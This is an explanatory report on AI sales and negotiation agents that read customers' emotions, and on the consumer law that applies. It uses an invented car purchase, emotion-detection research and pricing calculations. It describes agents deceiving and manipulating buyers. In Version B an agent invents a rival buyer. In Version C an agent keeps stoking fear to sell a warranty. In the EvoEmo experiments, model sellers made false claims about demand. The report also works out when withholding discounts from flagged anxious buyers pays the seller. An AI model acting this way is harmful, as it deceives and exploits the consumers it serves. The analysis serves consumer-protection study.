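# AI sales and negotiation agents that exploit consumers' emotions, and the consumer law that applies

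## What an emotion-reading sales agent does, and a car purchase to test the law on

An AI sales agent is software that talks with customers on a seller's behalf and can change its offers, terms or arguments during the conversation. Retailers, car dealers, lenders and subscription services use such agents by text and by phone. Current agents typically run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, connected to the seller's catalogue, prices and order system. Some vendors also advertise emotion inference, in which the software estimates from a customer's words, voice, face or behaviour whether the person is frustrated, afraid or in a hurry. A seller can use that estimate to calm a worried customer, or to withhold a discount because a worried customer is less likely to leave without buying.

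Human salespeople have always done both, and the law has long limited the second. Courts can undo some contracts obtained through pressure, and consumer statutes ban particular deceptive and high-pressure tactics. Those rules are easiest to apply when a salesperson lies, makes a threat or refuses to leave a customer's home. They are harder to apply to an agent that quietly reads every customer's mood, says nothing false and charges anxious customers more.

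A general assistant should help a person decide, including deciding not to buy, while a sales agent works for the seller and should move a suitable customer towards a purchase. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, ran a small test of how much of that difference comes from the instructions. The same model, GPT-5-nano, answered five invented shopping questions twice, once instructed to act as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. It gave a next step towards a purchase in all five cases under the sales instructions and in two under the assistant instructions. It picked a clearly suitable product in three of the five cases under either set. The test is too small to prove much, but a customer could not have seen which instructions the model was following.

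### Where sales agents are in use

The largest set of data comes from retail chat. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomized trial of Javo, a sales agent that Tannenbaum's own company operates, on 100 live websites between May and September 2026. The 14.8 million visitors saw either no agent, Javo, a rival agent built on a general-purpose model or, on some sites, the shop's human chat staff. Sites earned 10.0% more per visitor with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9%), even though only about 8% of visitors wrote to it. Javo did about as well as human staff. Of the people who chatted with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a serious sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with humans, and a conversation with Javo cost about 2% as much.

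Javo's instructions and filters banned false scarcity, false urgency and invented reviews, and auditors found prohibited pressure tactics in 0.01% of the messages they checked. So an agent can apparently match ordinary sales staff without inventing deadlines. However, the vendor ran the study, drew many of the sites from its founder's network and claims no independent statistical review. The trial also provides little evidence about emotion, because Tannenbaum checked the transcripts for four sales behaviours (asking about needs, tying a recommendation to them, answering objections and proposing a next step) but not for reading the customer's mood.

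Car dealers use AI agents too. When Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell a 2021 BMW that needed major repairs back to BMW Toronto, the dealer's agent, "Quinn", answered by text. Currier (2026), in *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot*, quotes the original CBC report, in which Quinn expresses sympathy for Giacomelli's car troubles. Quinn offered $27,162.79, exactly what Giacomelli still owed on the car. The Autopian recounts that Quinn then reportedly called a counter-offer of $28,000 reasonable and suggested coming in to "lock in today at 3:30". Moments later, a human sales consultant phoned to revoke the offer. According to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*, Quinn had never identified itself as AI, and the dealer reinstated the original offer only after CBC called. The dealer said that the software had mistaken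 the loan balance for the purchase price, and that only humans will make buy-back offers from now on.

Car sales entirely in a chat window are still the exception. Kern's *When a Car Dealership Chatbot Makes Promises the Seller Won't Keep* cites a survey of 2,300 recent buyers by the market researcher Cox Automotive, in which 37% wanted to settle the final price online and 19% did.

In debt collection, the evidence is older and points the other way. A Chinese online lender gave half of a random sample of overdue debts to AI callers for the first five days and the other half to people. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found that by day five the AI callers had collected a share of the overdue balance 12 percentage points lower than the human callers had. Borrowers were also less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, and less likely to keep that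 promise. But the data go back to 2021, and language models have since become much better at conversation. In the experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted people's views on British policy questions by 5.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than laypeople who had come through a persuasion tournament. People give up an opinion more easily than money, so the newer result does not simply overturn the older one. According to *How does voice AI work in debt collection?* (2026), by the vendor Zowie, an AI agent already closes binding payment plans on live calls, while a separate engine sets every offer and the agent only voices it.

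The public evidence on subscription cancellation is mostly about incentives. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, ties its fees to results. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists "a saved cancellation" among the results a client can pay for, so Sierra can earn a fee when a customer who wanted to cancel stays. The pricing model doesn't determine how the agent persuades them. Sacra, an investment-research site, describes a Sierra product from July 2026 whose agents contact customers first, making calls and sending follow-up texts over weeks or months, for uses including insurance sales.

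None of these deployments comes with evidence that an agent gave a customer worse terms because of an inferred emotion. The closest is an advertising claim in Boostly's *What Is an AI Voice Agent for Collections?*, which promises voice agents that "detect emotional cues, and respond with appropriate empathy or firmness" but includes no test of whether they do. Other sources only warn of the risk. The Regulatory Review's *A Modern Consumer Bill of Rights in the Age of AI* asks readers to imagine an agent that learns when a person is emotionally vulnerable and times its suggestions to match, such as ice cream delivered after a break-up. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice of setting individual prices from personal data. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from Britain's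 consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, is more measured. It found that businesses already use agents in sales and service, mostly for narrow tasks and with frequent handovers to humans, and it listed manipulation as a risk that personalised agents may increase.

The fear is reasonable, because a chat agent can covertly steer people's choices when instructed to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 people choose an e-book and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chat agent was told to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of those people reported noticing any bias. This was an experiment with books rather than cars, and the steering did not depend on reading anyone's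 emotions.

### What Maya's urgency is worth

An invented case helps show what an inferred emotion could add. Maya's car has died, and she needs another by Monday to keep her job. At night she chats with a dealer's sales agent about a car that cost the dealer 10,000 euros. She would pay up to 11,400 euros for it, while a buyer under no pressure would pay at most 10,800.

Those limits are called reservation prices. A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it would still rather deal than walk away. Assume the dealer's is the 10,000 euros the car cost it, though a dealer who expected a keener buyer next week would hold out for more. Any price between the two limits leaves both sides better off than no deal. The gain to divide is therefore 800 euros if the dealer sells to the calm buyer and 1,400 euros if it sells to Maya.

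The same car is worth another 600 euros to Maya only because her outside option, meaning what she is left with if the talks fail, is worse than the calm buyer's. The calm buyer can keep looking next week, but Maya may lose her job.

Each side then makes concessions, moving from its own last offer towards the other side's. If each pair split the gain evenly, the calm buyer would pay 10,400 euros and Maya 10,700, so her need would cost her 300 euros even if nobody tried to use it. A seller that knew her limit could do much better by refusing to go below, say, 11,300. Normally neither side knows the other's limit, which protects people like Maya. Emotion inference matters commercially because it can weaken that protection. A fair guess that she will not leave is enough, even if the seller never learns that her limit is 11,400.

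AI agents can bargain badly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that language models negotiating debt repayments conceded more than human negotiators did. The same weakness can hurt consumers who use a buying agent, which is software that searches, negotiates or buys for them. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a test in which the buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the buying agent agreed to pay $900. Both results were published in the first half of 2025, so the models tested are old by now.

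Maya's urgency comes partly from her deadline and partly from how she feels, and either can change without the other. If she were perfectly calm but had the same deadline, she might still pay 11,400 euros. Other people pay extra because of feeling alone. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* reports research in which car buyers would pay roughly $1,100 more just to avoid haggling. An agent reading a chat will often be unable to tell a buyer's circumstances from their feelings, and the dealer has no commercial reason to care which one makes the buyer pay more.

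### Noticing, helping, exploiting and causing

Suppose Maya types, well after midnight, that she has to be at work on Monday and cannot go through this again. The agent can notice that she is worried and in a hurry without changing what it offers her. It can use what it noticed to help her, by showing her only cars that she can drive away before Monday. It can also exploit her emotions, which here means using her inferred emotional state to obtain terms or a decision she would otherwise have refused. Or it can cause an emotion she didn't already have, which requires no inference. For example, it can show a countdown clock, which frightens people even if the agent knows nothing about them.

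A single line in the seller's instructions may determine whether the software helps or exploits a buyer. If it labels Maya's conversation "urgent", one dealer's rule might be to first show her the cars that are ready for collection, while another's might be to refuse her a discount. An inspector who examined only the emotion inference could not tell the two dealers apart, because the label and its accuracy are the same for both. A third dealer might apply both rules, in which case Maya would get quick service at full price and quite possibly leave a good review.

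It is also hard to tell from a conversation alone whether a sales agent is exploiting a buyer's emotions. Quinn's sympathy about the repairs and the invitation to lock in the deal that afternoon could be read as kindness and convenience, or as an attempt to lower the buyer's guard and then impose a deadline. But the reported explanation was that the software had misread a number.

The definition of exploitation also depends on what "otherwise" means. If it means "if she had been under no pressure", then every price above 10,800 euros exploits Maya, even one from a dealer who knows nothing about her and quotes everybody the same price. That seems too broad. A more useful comparison is with what would have happened if the agent had noticed her state but not used it against her. Only the dealer's records are likely to show the price she would have got in that case.

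### The purchase in three versions

The facts about Maya, the car and the two limits stay the same throughout.

In Version A, the agent infers from the chat that Maya is in a hurry. It gives calmer buyers a discount on this car and withholds it from her. It says nothing false, and she buys at a price within her limit.

In Version B, the agent tells Maya that another buyer is arriving at five o'clock. There is no other buyer. She agrees to take the car before the supposed rival can.

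In Version C, the agent detects that Maya is afraid of another breakdown. It keeps telling her facts about breakdowns, all of them true, until she adds a 900-euro warranty.

A swindle usually combines a lie, a loss and the use of someone's feelings, but here they don't all occur together. Most people will probably call Version B the worst because the agent lies, though the lie has little to do with emotion inference. It would be just as false if the agent told it to the calm buyer, and reading Maya's mood would only help the agent choose whom to tell it to and when. If Maya was going to buy the car at that price anyway, the invented rival hurried her but cost her no money.

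Version A prompts the opposite intuitions. Every sentence is true, and the dealer did not owe anyone a discount. Still, Maya may pay hundreds of euros more than the next customer because of how she sounded in a chat. Anyone who thinks this is wrong has to explain how it differs from ordinary haggling, in which relaxed buyers also do better. One possible difference is that Maya might guard her face and voice in a showroom but does not know that the agent is inferring her emotions from her messages. But a dealer who gave discounts only to customers who asked could charge Maya the same price if she did not ask, without inferring anything, and few people would call that exploitation. So the objection is either to the price or to how the dealer set it, and the two call for different remedies.

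Version C is the hardest to classify. The risk is real, and a warranty may be the right purchase for someone who cannot afford a second breakdown. If the agent mentions the facts once, it is giving advice. By the tenth time, it is exploiting the fear it noticed and, increasingly, causing it, although no single message marks the point where advice stopped. The outcome doesn't settle the question either. If the gearbox fails in the spring, Maya will be glad she bought the warranty. If the covered repairs would cost 300 euros on average, then 600 of the 900 euros she paid bought relief from a worry that the agent had kept alive, though some people would still think that money well spent.

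## How software infers frustration, fear or urgency

Software hardly needs to infer Maya's urgency, because she types that she has to be at work on Monday. It can record that deadline the same way it records a delivery date. In Version A, the dealer's agent could withhold her discount by applying a rule about deadlines, without estimating any emotion. Her fear in Version C is harder to detect because she may never mention it, so the agent has to estimate it from how she writes or, on the phone, how she sounds.

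Emotion software also needs a set of labels or scales for classifying emotions. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ones. A common set has six labels: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Other systems place a person on scales, such as valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). Frustration and urgency are not among the six labels, so a developer who wants to label them has to add them.

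### What the software can measure

Facts that the customer states are the easiest input. The software extracts a date, a budget or a reason, stores it as it would a preferred colour, and treats it as a deadline or a need. This inference is wrong whenever the customer is bluffing or has left something out. For example, someone who wants a car by Monday may not have mentioned that they have a good bus service.

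Software that infers emotion from text analyses the choice of words and, in newer systems, the conversation around them, and returns a label or a score for each emotion. This works fairly well on short English texts. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the best English system reached a macro-F1 of 0.823. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and "macro" means that rare emotions count as much as common ones. Results were much worse in some other languages. The best score in Emakhuwa, which is spoken in Mozambique, was 0.325.

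Customers give the software little to work with. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) studied 555 conversations with a working appointment-booking system, whose users averaged about three words a turn. The company's existing filter, a list of insults, swear words and negative expressions, caught 1% of the frustrated conversations. The best ready-made sentiment classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.65. GPT-4o, an older language model, scored 0.86 when it had the whole conversation and 0.67 when it had only the last message. The labels used to calculate these scores were uncertain, because the three experts who supplied them agreed only moderately about who was frustrated.

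A person's earlier messages may also help software infer their emotions. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) compared real ChatGPT conversations with users' own reports of dissatisfaction and found that dissatisfaction could be detected "to some extent". Useful clues included departures from a user's earlier style. If that holds for shoppers, a seller that keeps old chats will detect dissatisfaction more accurately in returning customers than in new ones.

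Voice adds pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pauses, but the accuracy figures are lower. In a 2025 challenge on podcast speech with eight emotions, the organisers' baseline had a macro-F1 of 32.93%. *ABHINAYA* (2025) describes the system that came fourth with 41.81% and later reached 44.02%. Most research recordings are also easier to classify than real calls, because actors made them. Of the 35 collections that Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) assembled for the benchmark *VoxEmo*, 28 are acted. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) tested frustration detection on only 30 real calls, all to a clinical voice agent.

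Language models that accept audio infer emotion mostly from the words rather than the tone of voice. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, played models emotionally neutral sentences, such as a remark about the time, spoken in different emotional tones. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right emotion 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The problem persists in newer models. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) found that seven of eight models detected strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in a voice unless the words also expressed frustration. The mildly frustrated voices were synthetic, so frustration in real voices may be easier or harder to detect.

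A model's stated confidence is little help in identifying its mistakes. In *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026), Gemini labelled acted German speech with an average confidence of 0.82, and its labels matched the intended emotion in 30.1% of cases. Some labels didn't match because Gemini could choose its own words for the emotions, but a dealer who acted only on confident readings would still act on many wrong ones.

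Face-reading software takes photographs or video, measures the person's expression and how it changes, and returns the same kinds of labels or scales. It fails when the expression doesn't match the feeling, as when somebody scowls from concentration or smiles out of politeness. It also needs a camera, which Maya's text chat doesn't have. The difference between analysing faces and analysing text also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition by reference to biometric data.

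The remaining signals are behavioural, such as how fast a customer replies, how often they return to the same car, and whether they repeat a request or hang up. These signals are easy to collect but ambiguous. A customer may reply quickly because they are panicking or because they are already at a keyboard. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues point out that people hang up for reasons unrelated to frustration, and that some frustrated people stay on. All the detection methods they tried also struggled with long negotiations, misclassifying repeated refusals of a time slot as frustration. This error matters for a bargaining agent because relaxed customers also refuse repeatedly when they haggle.

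### Three ways to produce a reading

The oldest of the three methods in common use is a classifier. People label thousands of example messages by hand, and training adjusts a model until its scores match their labels. The model then gives each new message a score for each emotion, and the seller decides how high the fear score must be for a message to count as fearful. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but many score each message without considering the rest of the conversation. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such classifier, trained on tweets, labelled the question "What if the shirt has been damaged?" as joy.

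GPT-4o labelled the same question as fear. A general language model needs no special training for this. The developer writes a prompt containing the task, a few labelled examples and the conversation so far, and asks the model to divide a total weight of 1 among the emotions. The model might score Maya's midnight message as 0.5 fear, 0.2 sadness and 0.3 neutral. The developer can add "urgency" to the list with one more line. But the result depends on how the developer words the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues gave one speech model five versions of a prompt, its best and worst macro-F1 scores differed by more than 20 points on 11 of the 35 collections.

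Neither method, as described, keeps a running estimate of the customer's state. A hidden Markov model does. It assumes that the customer is in some state that the software cannot observe, that the state tends to persist from one message to the next, and that each state makes some messages likelier than others. The developer supplies those tendencies as two tables of probabilities, and the software revises its belief after every message:

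$$b_t(s) \propto P(o_t \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s')\, b_{t-1}(s')$$

Here *b* is the belief, *s* a possible state now, *s′* a possible state one message ago and *o* the latest message. The sum carries the old belief forward, the factor in front adjusts it for the new evidence, and the software then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose Maya is either worried or calm, and the software starts with a 30% probability that she is worried. A worried customer stays worried at the next message with probability 0.8, and a calm one becomes worried with probability 0.1. Before the software analyses the next message, the probability that she is worried is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. A classifier then flags the message as worried. It flags 60% of worried customers' messages and 20% of calm customers', so "worried" gets 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.186 and "calm" gets 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.138. Dividing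 0.186 by the sum of the two, 0.324, gives a probability of about 57% that she is worried. A second flagged message would raise it to 75%, and an unflagged one after that would lower it to 46%. All the probabilities are invented, but they show how keeping track of earlier messages lets one odd message change the estimate without settling it.

### What EQ-Negotiator tracks

*EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and Brintrup, 2025) describes a debt-collection system that uses this kind of model. A language model first labels each of the debtor's messages with one of seven emotional states. The agent normally uses a table of payoffs to choose which emotion to express in reply. The hidden Markov model takes over only when at least four of the debtor's last five messages were negative.

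The equations define the hidden state as the creditor's own strategic mode (cooperative, confrontational, distressed or strategic), although the abstract says that the system tracks the debtor's emotional states. The debtor's emotion is used only as part of the evidence. The initial probabilities were based on psychological theories, and the system was meant to refine them as it negotiated. The model therefore mainly chooses the agent's next tone, and is a poor example of software that infers how a person feels.

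In simulations against a debtor with no particular emotional instructions, a small Llama model reached agreement in 70% of cases with EQ-Negotiator and 40% without it, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 95% to 100%. But the comparison agents had no emotional guidance, so the gain might come simply from telling a model which tone to take. Another language model also played every debtor, and recognizing sadness in a model told to sound sad throughout is much easier than inferring Maya's emotions.

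### What 2,025 staged disputes showed

The best evidence involving people comes from Rakshit and colleagues, who analysed 2,025 text conversations between online participants playing a buyer and a seller. The buyer had ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and received the wrong item, but the seller was told that the jersey had never been advertised as a Kobe Bryant one. Each had posted a bad review of the other, and they argued over a refund, the reviews and an apology, with a bonus for meeting their goals. About 19% of the disputes ended without agreement, compared with 3% in an earlier set of negotiations over camping supplies. The failure rate was 33% where participants reported the most frustration and 6% where they reported the least.

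GPT-4o read each turn along with the conversation before it and divided a weight of 1 among joy, anger, fear, surprise, compassion, sadness and neutral. Averaged over a conversation, its anger ratings correlated at 0.544 with the frustration that participants reported, and its fear ratings at 0.360. For the tweet-trained classifier, the correlations were 0.294 and 0.026. However, the questionnaire asked whether each side had *expressed* frustration, so even this comparison doesn't test whether the ratings match what people felt.

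The researchers then tried to use the average emotion ratings alone to predict how each participant in 406 of the conversations would feel about the result, the fairness of the process, the relationship and themselves. In some cases the ratings explained over 40% of the variance, with the highest figures for buyers' feelings about the process and the relationship. Averaged over all the measures, GPT-4o's ratings explained 26.7%. Earlier work on negotiations had found that recognised anger explained about 5% of the variance in satisfaction.

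Part of the jump from 5% to 40% comes from better software, because the older classifier explained only 11.2% on average in the same disputes. Part probably comes from the setting, since a quarrel over a wrong jersey produces more anger than dividing up firewood. Maya is negotiating a new deal, so in that respect her purchase is closer to the 5% case. Both figures concern satisfaction, not how much she would pay a dealer.

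The percentage of variance explained describes a group. It is the share of the differences in people's scores that the emotion ratings account for. If the ratings explain 40% of the variance, the typical error in guessing one person's score is only about 23% smaller than it would be if we guessed the average for everybody. If they explain 5%, the error is about 2.5% smaller. If the scores follow bell curves, the ratings would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 72% of the time at 40%, and 57% of the time at 5%, compared with 50% by chance. The percentages also measure fit to finished conversations, while a sales agent has to decide on its next offer during the conversation.

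### Whether emotions can be read at all

Some emotion scientists think it is a mistake to infer feelings from expressions, because no expression reliably indicates one feeling. Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and cite a well-known review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues on inferring emotion from facial movements. People can be angry without scowling, or scowl for other reasons, and what an expression means varies with the person, the situation and the culture. Software trained on other people's labels therefore learns how emotions look to observers, which may differ from what the person feels.

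Studies that ask people about their own emotions give this objection some support. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Human readers who shared the poster's age group, gender and race matched those labels with an F1 of 0.32, and other readers with 0.28. Language models did better, at 0.40, but that is still less than half the best English score in the SemEval contest. The tasks differ in the number of categories, 28 for Li and colleagues and six for the contest. They also differ in the standard of truth, because Li and colleagues compared labels with the posters' own, while the contest rewarded systems for agreeing with readers. Muhammad and colleagues say that their data record perceived emotions, and that systems built on them may be unreliable for individual cases.

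*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) found the same gap in speech. In natural monologues, models' estimates of how agitated speakers were barely agreed with the speakers' own ratings. Agreement on how positive or negative speakers felt was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect, but it rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the better models when the subject mattered a great deal to the speaker. Losing a job matters to Maya, so software may well detect that she is unhappy, but it is much more doubtful that it could tell panic from weariness.

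The dealer only needs to know whether customers who write like Maya tend to pay full price, not what she feels. It could train a model on old chats to predict who still buys after being refused a discount, using deadlines, wording, reply times and a "fear" score. If the score improves the prediction, it is useful to the dealer even if it measures something other than fear. How useful it is depends on how the agent uses it to make an offer.

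This reply correctly describes what a seller needs but doesn't show that sellers have it. Neither the staged disputes nor the EQ-Negotiator simulations tested whether an emotion score predicts a real buyer's concessions, or whether it improves the prediction once the buyer has mentioned a deadline.

Unreliable readings also affect customers. The hypothetical classifier described earlier flags 60% of worried customers and 20% of calm ones. If one customer in five is worried, it flags 12 worried customers and 16 calm ones out of every 100. A dealer trying to exploit worry might still make money by refusing discounts to all 28, although most of them are calm. Rakshit and colleagues also warn that software may label certain groups as angry and treat them unfairly.

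A sales agent may not need a separate emotion reading. A language model produces each reply from the whole conversation, including its tone, so it could answer an anxious customer differently without ever producing a label such as "fear". If its instructions are to protect the dealer's margin, it might also concede less to her, even without a rule telling it to. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* provides some evidence against a general effect of this kind, since all eight models answered just as well when the user's words were frustrated. But the researchers tested single requests that they could score objectively, so the result may not apply to negotiating the price of a car, where no discount is objectively right.

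## How an inferred emotion becomes an offer or a tactic

The agent needs some way to turn a label such as "urgent" into a price, a contract term or an argument. Someone at the dealership can write a rule for this. The dealer can also train the agent on the results of negotiations, so that it finds profitable responses by trial and error. Or the dealer can train the agent simply to sell more, in which case it may learn to exploit worried customers even though nobody asked it to.

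### A rule that withholds a discount

Version A needs only one rule, which withholds the discount from customers who seem to be in a hurry. A language model can write every message while ordinary software controls which prices it may quote. Javo already has such limits. Tannenbaum gave it a list of allowed offers for each site, and a filter checked every price and discount against the shop's data before the customer saw it. A dealer could use the same software with a shorter list of offers for customers flagged as being in a hurry, and the filter would let the higher price through because the dealer had authorised it.

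Whether such a rule pays depends on how often the flag is right. Suppose the dealer lists the car at 11,400 euros and can offer a 600-euro discount, and make the following assumptions:

- Half of the people who enquire are pressed, like Maya, and will pay up to 11,400 euros. The other half are calm and will pay up to 10,800.
- The dealer knows these two limits but not which customer has which.
- Each car costs the dealer 10,000 euros, and there are enough cars for everyone.
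- The dealer quotes each customer one price, without haggling. Customers buy if the price is within their limit and otherwise leave for good.

Without a detector, the dealer has to charge everybody the same. At 10,800 euros everybody buys, and the dealer earns 800 euros per enquiry. At 11,400 only the pressed half buys, so the dealer earns 1,400 on half the enquiries, an average of 700. A price between the two would lose the calm buyers and earn less from the pressed ones, and a price below 10,800 would earn less from everybody. The most profitable single price is therefore 10,800 euros. Pressed buyers pay 600 less than they would be willing to, because the dealer doesn't want to lose the calm ones.

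If the dealer adds a detector that is right 80% of the time for each kind of buyer, the dealer gives the discount to everyone except the customers the detector flags as pressed.

| Buyer | Detector's reading | Share of enquiries | Price quoted | Profit on the enquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | Pressed | 40% | 11,400 | 1,400 |
| Pressed | Calm | 10% | 10,800 | 800 |
| Calm | Calm | 40% | 10,800 | 800 |
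| Calm | Pressed | 10% | 11,400 | 0 (no sale) |

The average profit per enquiry, weighted by each group's share, is 560 + 80 + 320 + 0 = 960 euros, 20% more than before. Four in five pressed buyers pay an extra 600 euros, so pressed buyers lose 480 euros on average. One in five calm buyers gets too high a quote and leaves without a car.

Averaged over all enquiries, the dealer gains 160 euros and pressed buyers lose 240 euros. The 80-euro difference is the value of lost sales to calm buyers.

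To find out how accurate the detector has to be, replace 80% with an unknown accuracy *q*. The profit per enquiry is then:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,1400q + 800(1-q)\,] + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 800q = 400 + 700q$$

This exceeds 800 euros when *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%, so under these assumptions a detector only slightly better than chance (50%) makes money.

That threshold depends on the share of customers who are pressed. A correct flag earns the dealer an extra 600 euros and a wrong one costs 800, so the dealer needs at least 57% of flagged customers to be pressed to break even. If only one customer in five is pressed, the detector must be right about 84% of the time to reach that figure. The hypothetical classifier from the previous section flags 60% of worried customers and 20% of calm ones. Assuming that worried customers are the pressed ones, the dealer profits if half of all customers are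 worried, because 75% of those flagged are then worried. If only one in five is worried, that share falls to 43% and the dealer loses money.

The result also depends on whether overcharged calm buyers leave for good. A chat agent can offer the discount when a customer starts to say goodbye. If that wins back half of the calm buyers, a wrong flag costs only 400 euros on average, and the rule is profitable once 40% of the flagged customers are pressed. The classifier that reaches 43% would then be profitable after all. This only works if pressed buyers don't discover that starting to leave gets them the discount, but someone who needs a car by Monday may be reluctant to try it.

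Competition limits what a dealer can charge. If another dealer nearby sells the same car for 10,800 euros and Maya has time to look, she won't pay much more than that here.

The deadline Maya typed could serve as the flag by itself, so an emotion score adds profit only if it identifies buyers under time pressure who haven't mentioned a deadline, or predicts which buyers with deadlines will give in.

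### A policy learned from results

A dealer that doesn't know which rule would be profitable can use reinforcement learning to find one. The agent negotiates many times, software scores each outcome by profit, and training makes the moves that led to high scores more likely. This produces a policy, which maps each situation to the next move or to the probabilities of several moves.

In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model, with 30 billion parameters, to sell three similar products to three simulated buyers. The seller had seven turns to divide among the buyers, who each hid how much they would pay. Training rewarded the seller's total profit and penalised broken rules, such as quoting a price below cost. The model's share of the available margin (the gap between cost and list price across all the products) rose from 18.4% to 42.5%. GPT-5.4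 got 31.5%, closing more deals than the trained model (78.1% against 64.7%) but at lower prices.

The trained model learned to turn down low opening offers and to work out which buyer valued which product. It offered 84% of the most profitable pairings of buyer and product, up from 55%. The reward did not measure either skill, but the model learned both because they increased profit.

These buyers had no emotions for the seller to read, and their limits were random numbers. If the same training used customers who sometimes sounded anxious, and the anxious ones accepted higher prices, the model would presumably learn to hold firm with them, for the same reason it learned to refuse low offers. The dealer would then have Version A without having to write a rule. This is an extrapolation that Liu and colleagues did not test.

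### EvoEmo and the emotions an agent expresses

Most research that combines emotion with learned negotiation instead studies which emotion an agent should *express*. Much of it comes from the Cambridge group that built EQ-Negotiator, the debt-collection system described earlier. In their experiments, language models play both sides. An angry or sad message can change what the other model writes, because models learn from human text, in which people respond to anger and sadness.

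Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimised a buying agent's emotions in *EvoEmo*. They treated the negotiation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a chain of decisions. At each step, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and a reward measures how well things went. In EvoEmo, the state consists of the turn number, the buyer's current emotion and the prices so far, and the action is the buyer's next message.

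The policy's main part is a seven-by-seven table covering anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Each row gives the probabilities of the buyer's next emotion based on the last one. After a neutral message, for example, the table might give a 60% chance of anger, 30% of sadness and 10% of staying neutral. The software picks an emotion at random according to these probabilities and instructs the language model to write its next message with that emotion.

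A failed negotiation earns a reward of zero. For a successful one, leaving out a constant factor, the reward is:

$$R = \frac{b}{1+\log e}$$

Here *b* is the buyer's saving as a share of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost, and *e* is the number of rounds. If the dealer asks 11,400 euros for a car that cost 10,000 and the buyer gets it for 10,700, then *b* is 0.5. With natural logarithms, the reward is about 0.18 after six rounds and 0.14 after twelve, so a policy that gets the same price in fewer rounds scores higher.

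A genetic algorithm then searches for a good table. It starts with a set of random policies, has each one negotiate, and favours those with the highest rewards. It creates new policies by joining part of one policy's emotion sequences to part of another's and by changing a few emotions at random. It then recalculates the tables from the new sequences and repeats the process.

Long and colleagues tested this on 20 cases from CraigslistBargain, a collection of negotiations over goods such as furniture, electronics and vehicles. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 played buyer and seller in every pairing, and the sellers had no emotional instructions. In one set of runs, the average discount from the seller's opening price rose from 11.4% after one round of evolution to 41.7% after five, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal rose from 90% to 100%. Buyers that stayed angry or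 disgusted also often got lower prices than buyers with no emotional instructions, but more of their negotiations broke down. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded mainly to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek sellers to sadness and fear.

The gains may not carry over to other opponents, because each policy was tested against the same sellers it had evolved against. Also, the published rule for drawing the buyer's next emotion depends only on the buyer's last one, so the buyer doesn't respond directly to how the seller seems to feel. EvoEmo is close to the reverse of Maya's situation, because it helps the buyer and works by displaying emotions rather than inferring them.

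Some of the sellers did act much like the agent in Version B, threatening to raise the price after a few more rounds or making false claims about demand. Long and colleagues attribute this to EvoEmo's optimisation, but they optimised only the buyers. It seems more likely that ordinary models, told only to get a good price, used these tactics without special training, perhaps in response to unusually tough buyers. That would be worse for consumers, since any dealer can give a model that instruction.

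### EmoDebt, EmoMAS and EmoDistill

Three later systems apply similar ideas on behalf of creditors and other parties. In *EmoDebt*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a creditor's agent the same kind of seven-by-seven table. They tuned the table with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next table to try. In 100 synthetic debt cases, the tuned creditor reached agreement more often with all four pairings of models. For one pairing, the tuned table gave a 96% chance of moving from a neutral tone to a sad one, perhaps to win sympathy.

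How much EmoDebt helps is unclear, because the paper's figures conflict. When GPT-4o-mini played both sides, the success rate rose to 99.7%, from 68.2% according to the text or 88.2% according to the results table. The text gives an average improvement of 46.2% and the table gives 31.1%, but each is about as large as the largest improvement among the four pairings. The four improvements in the table average about 21%.

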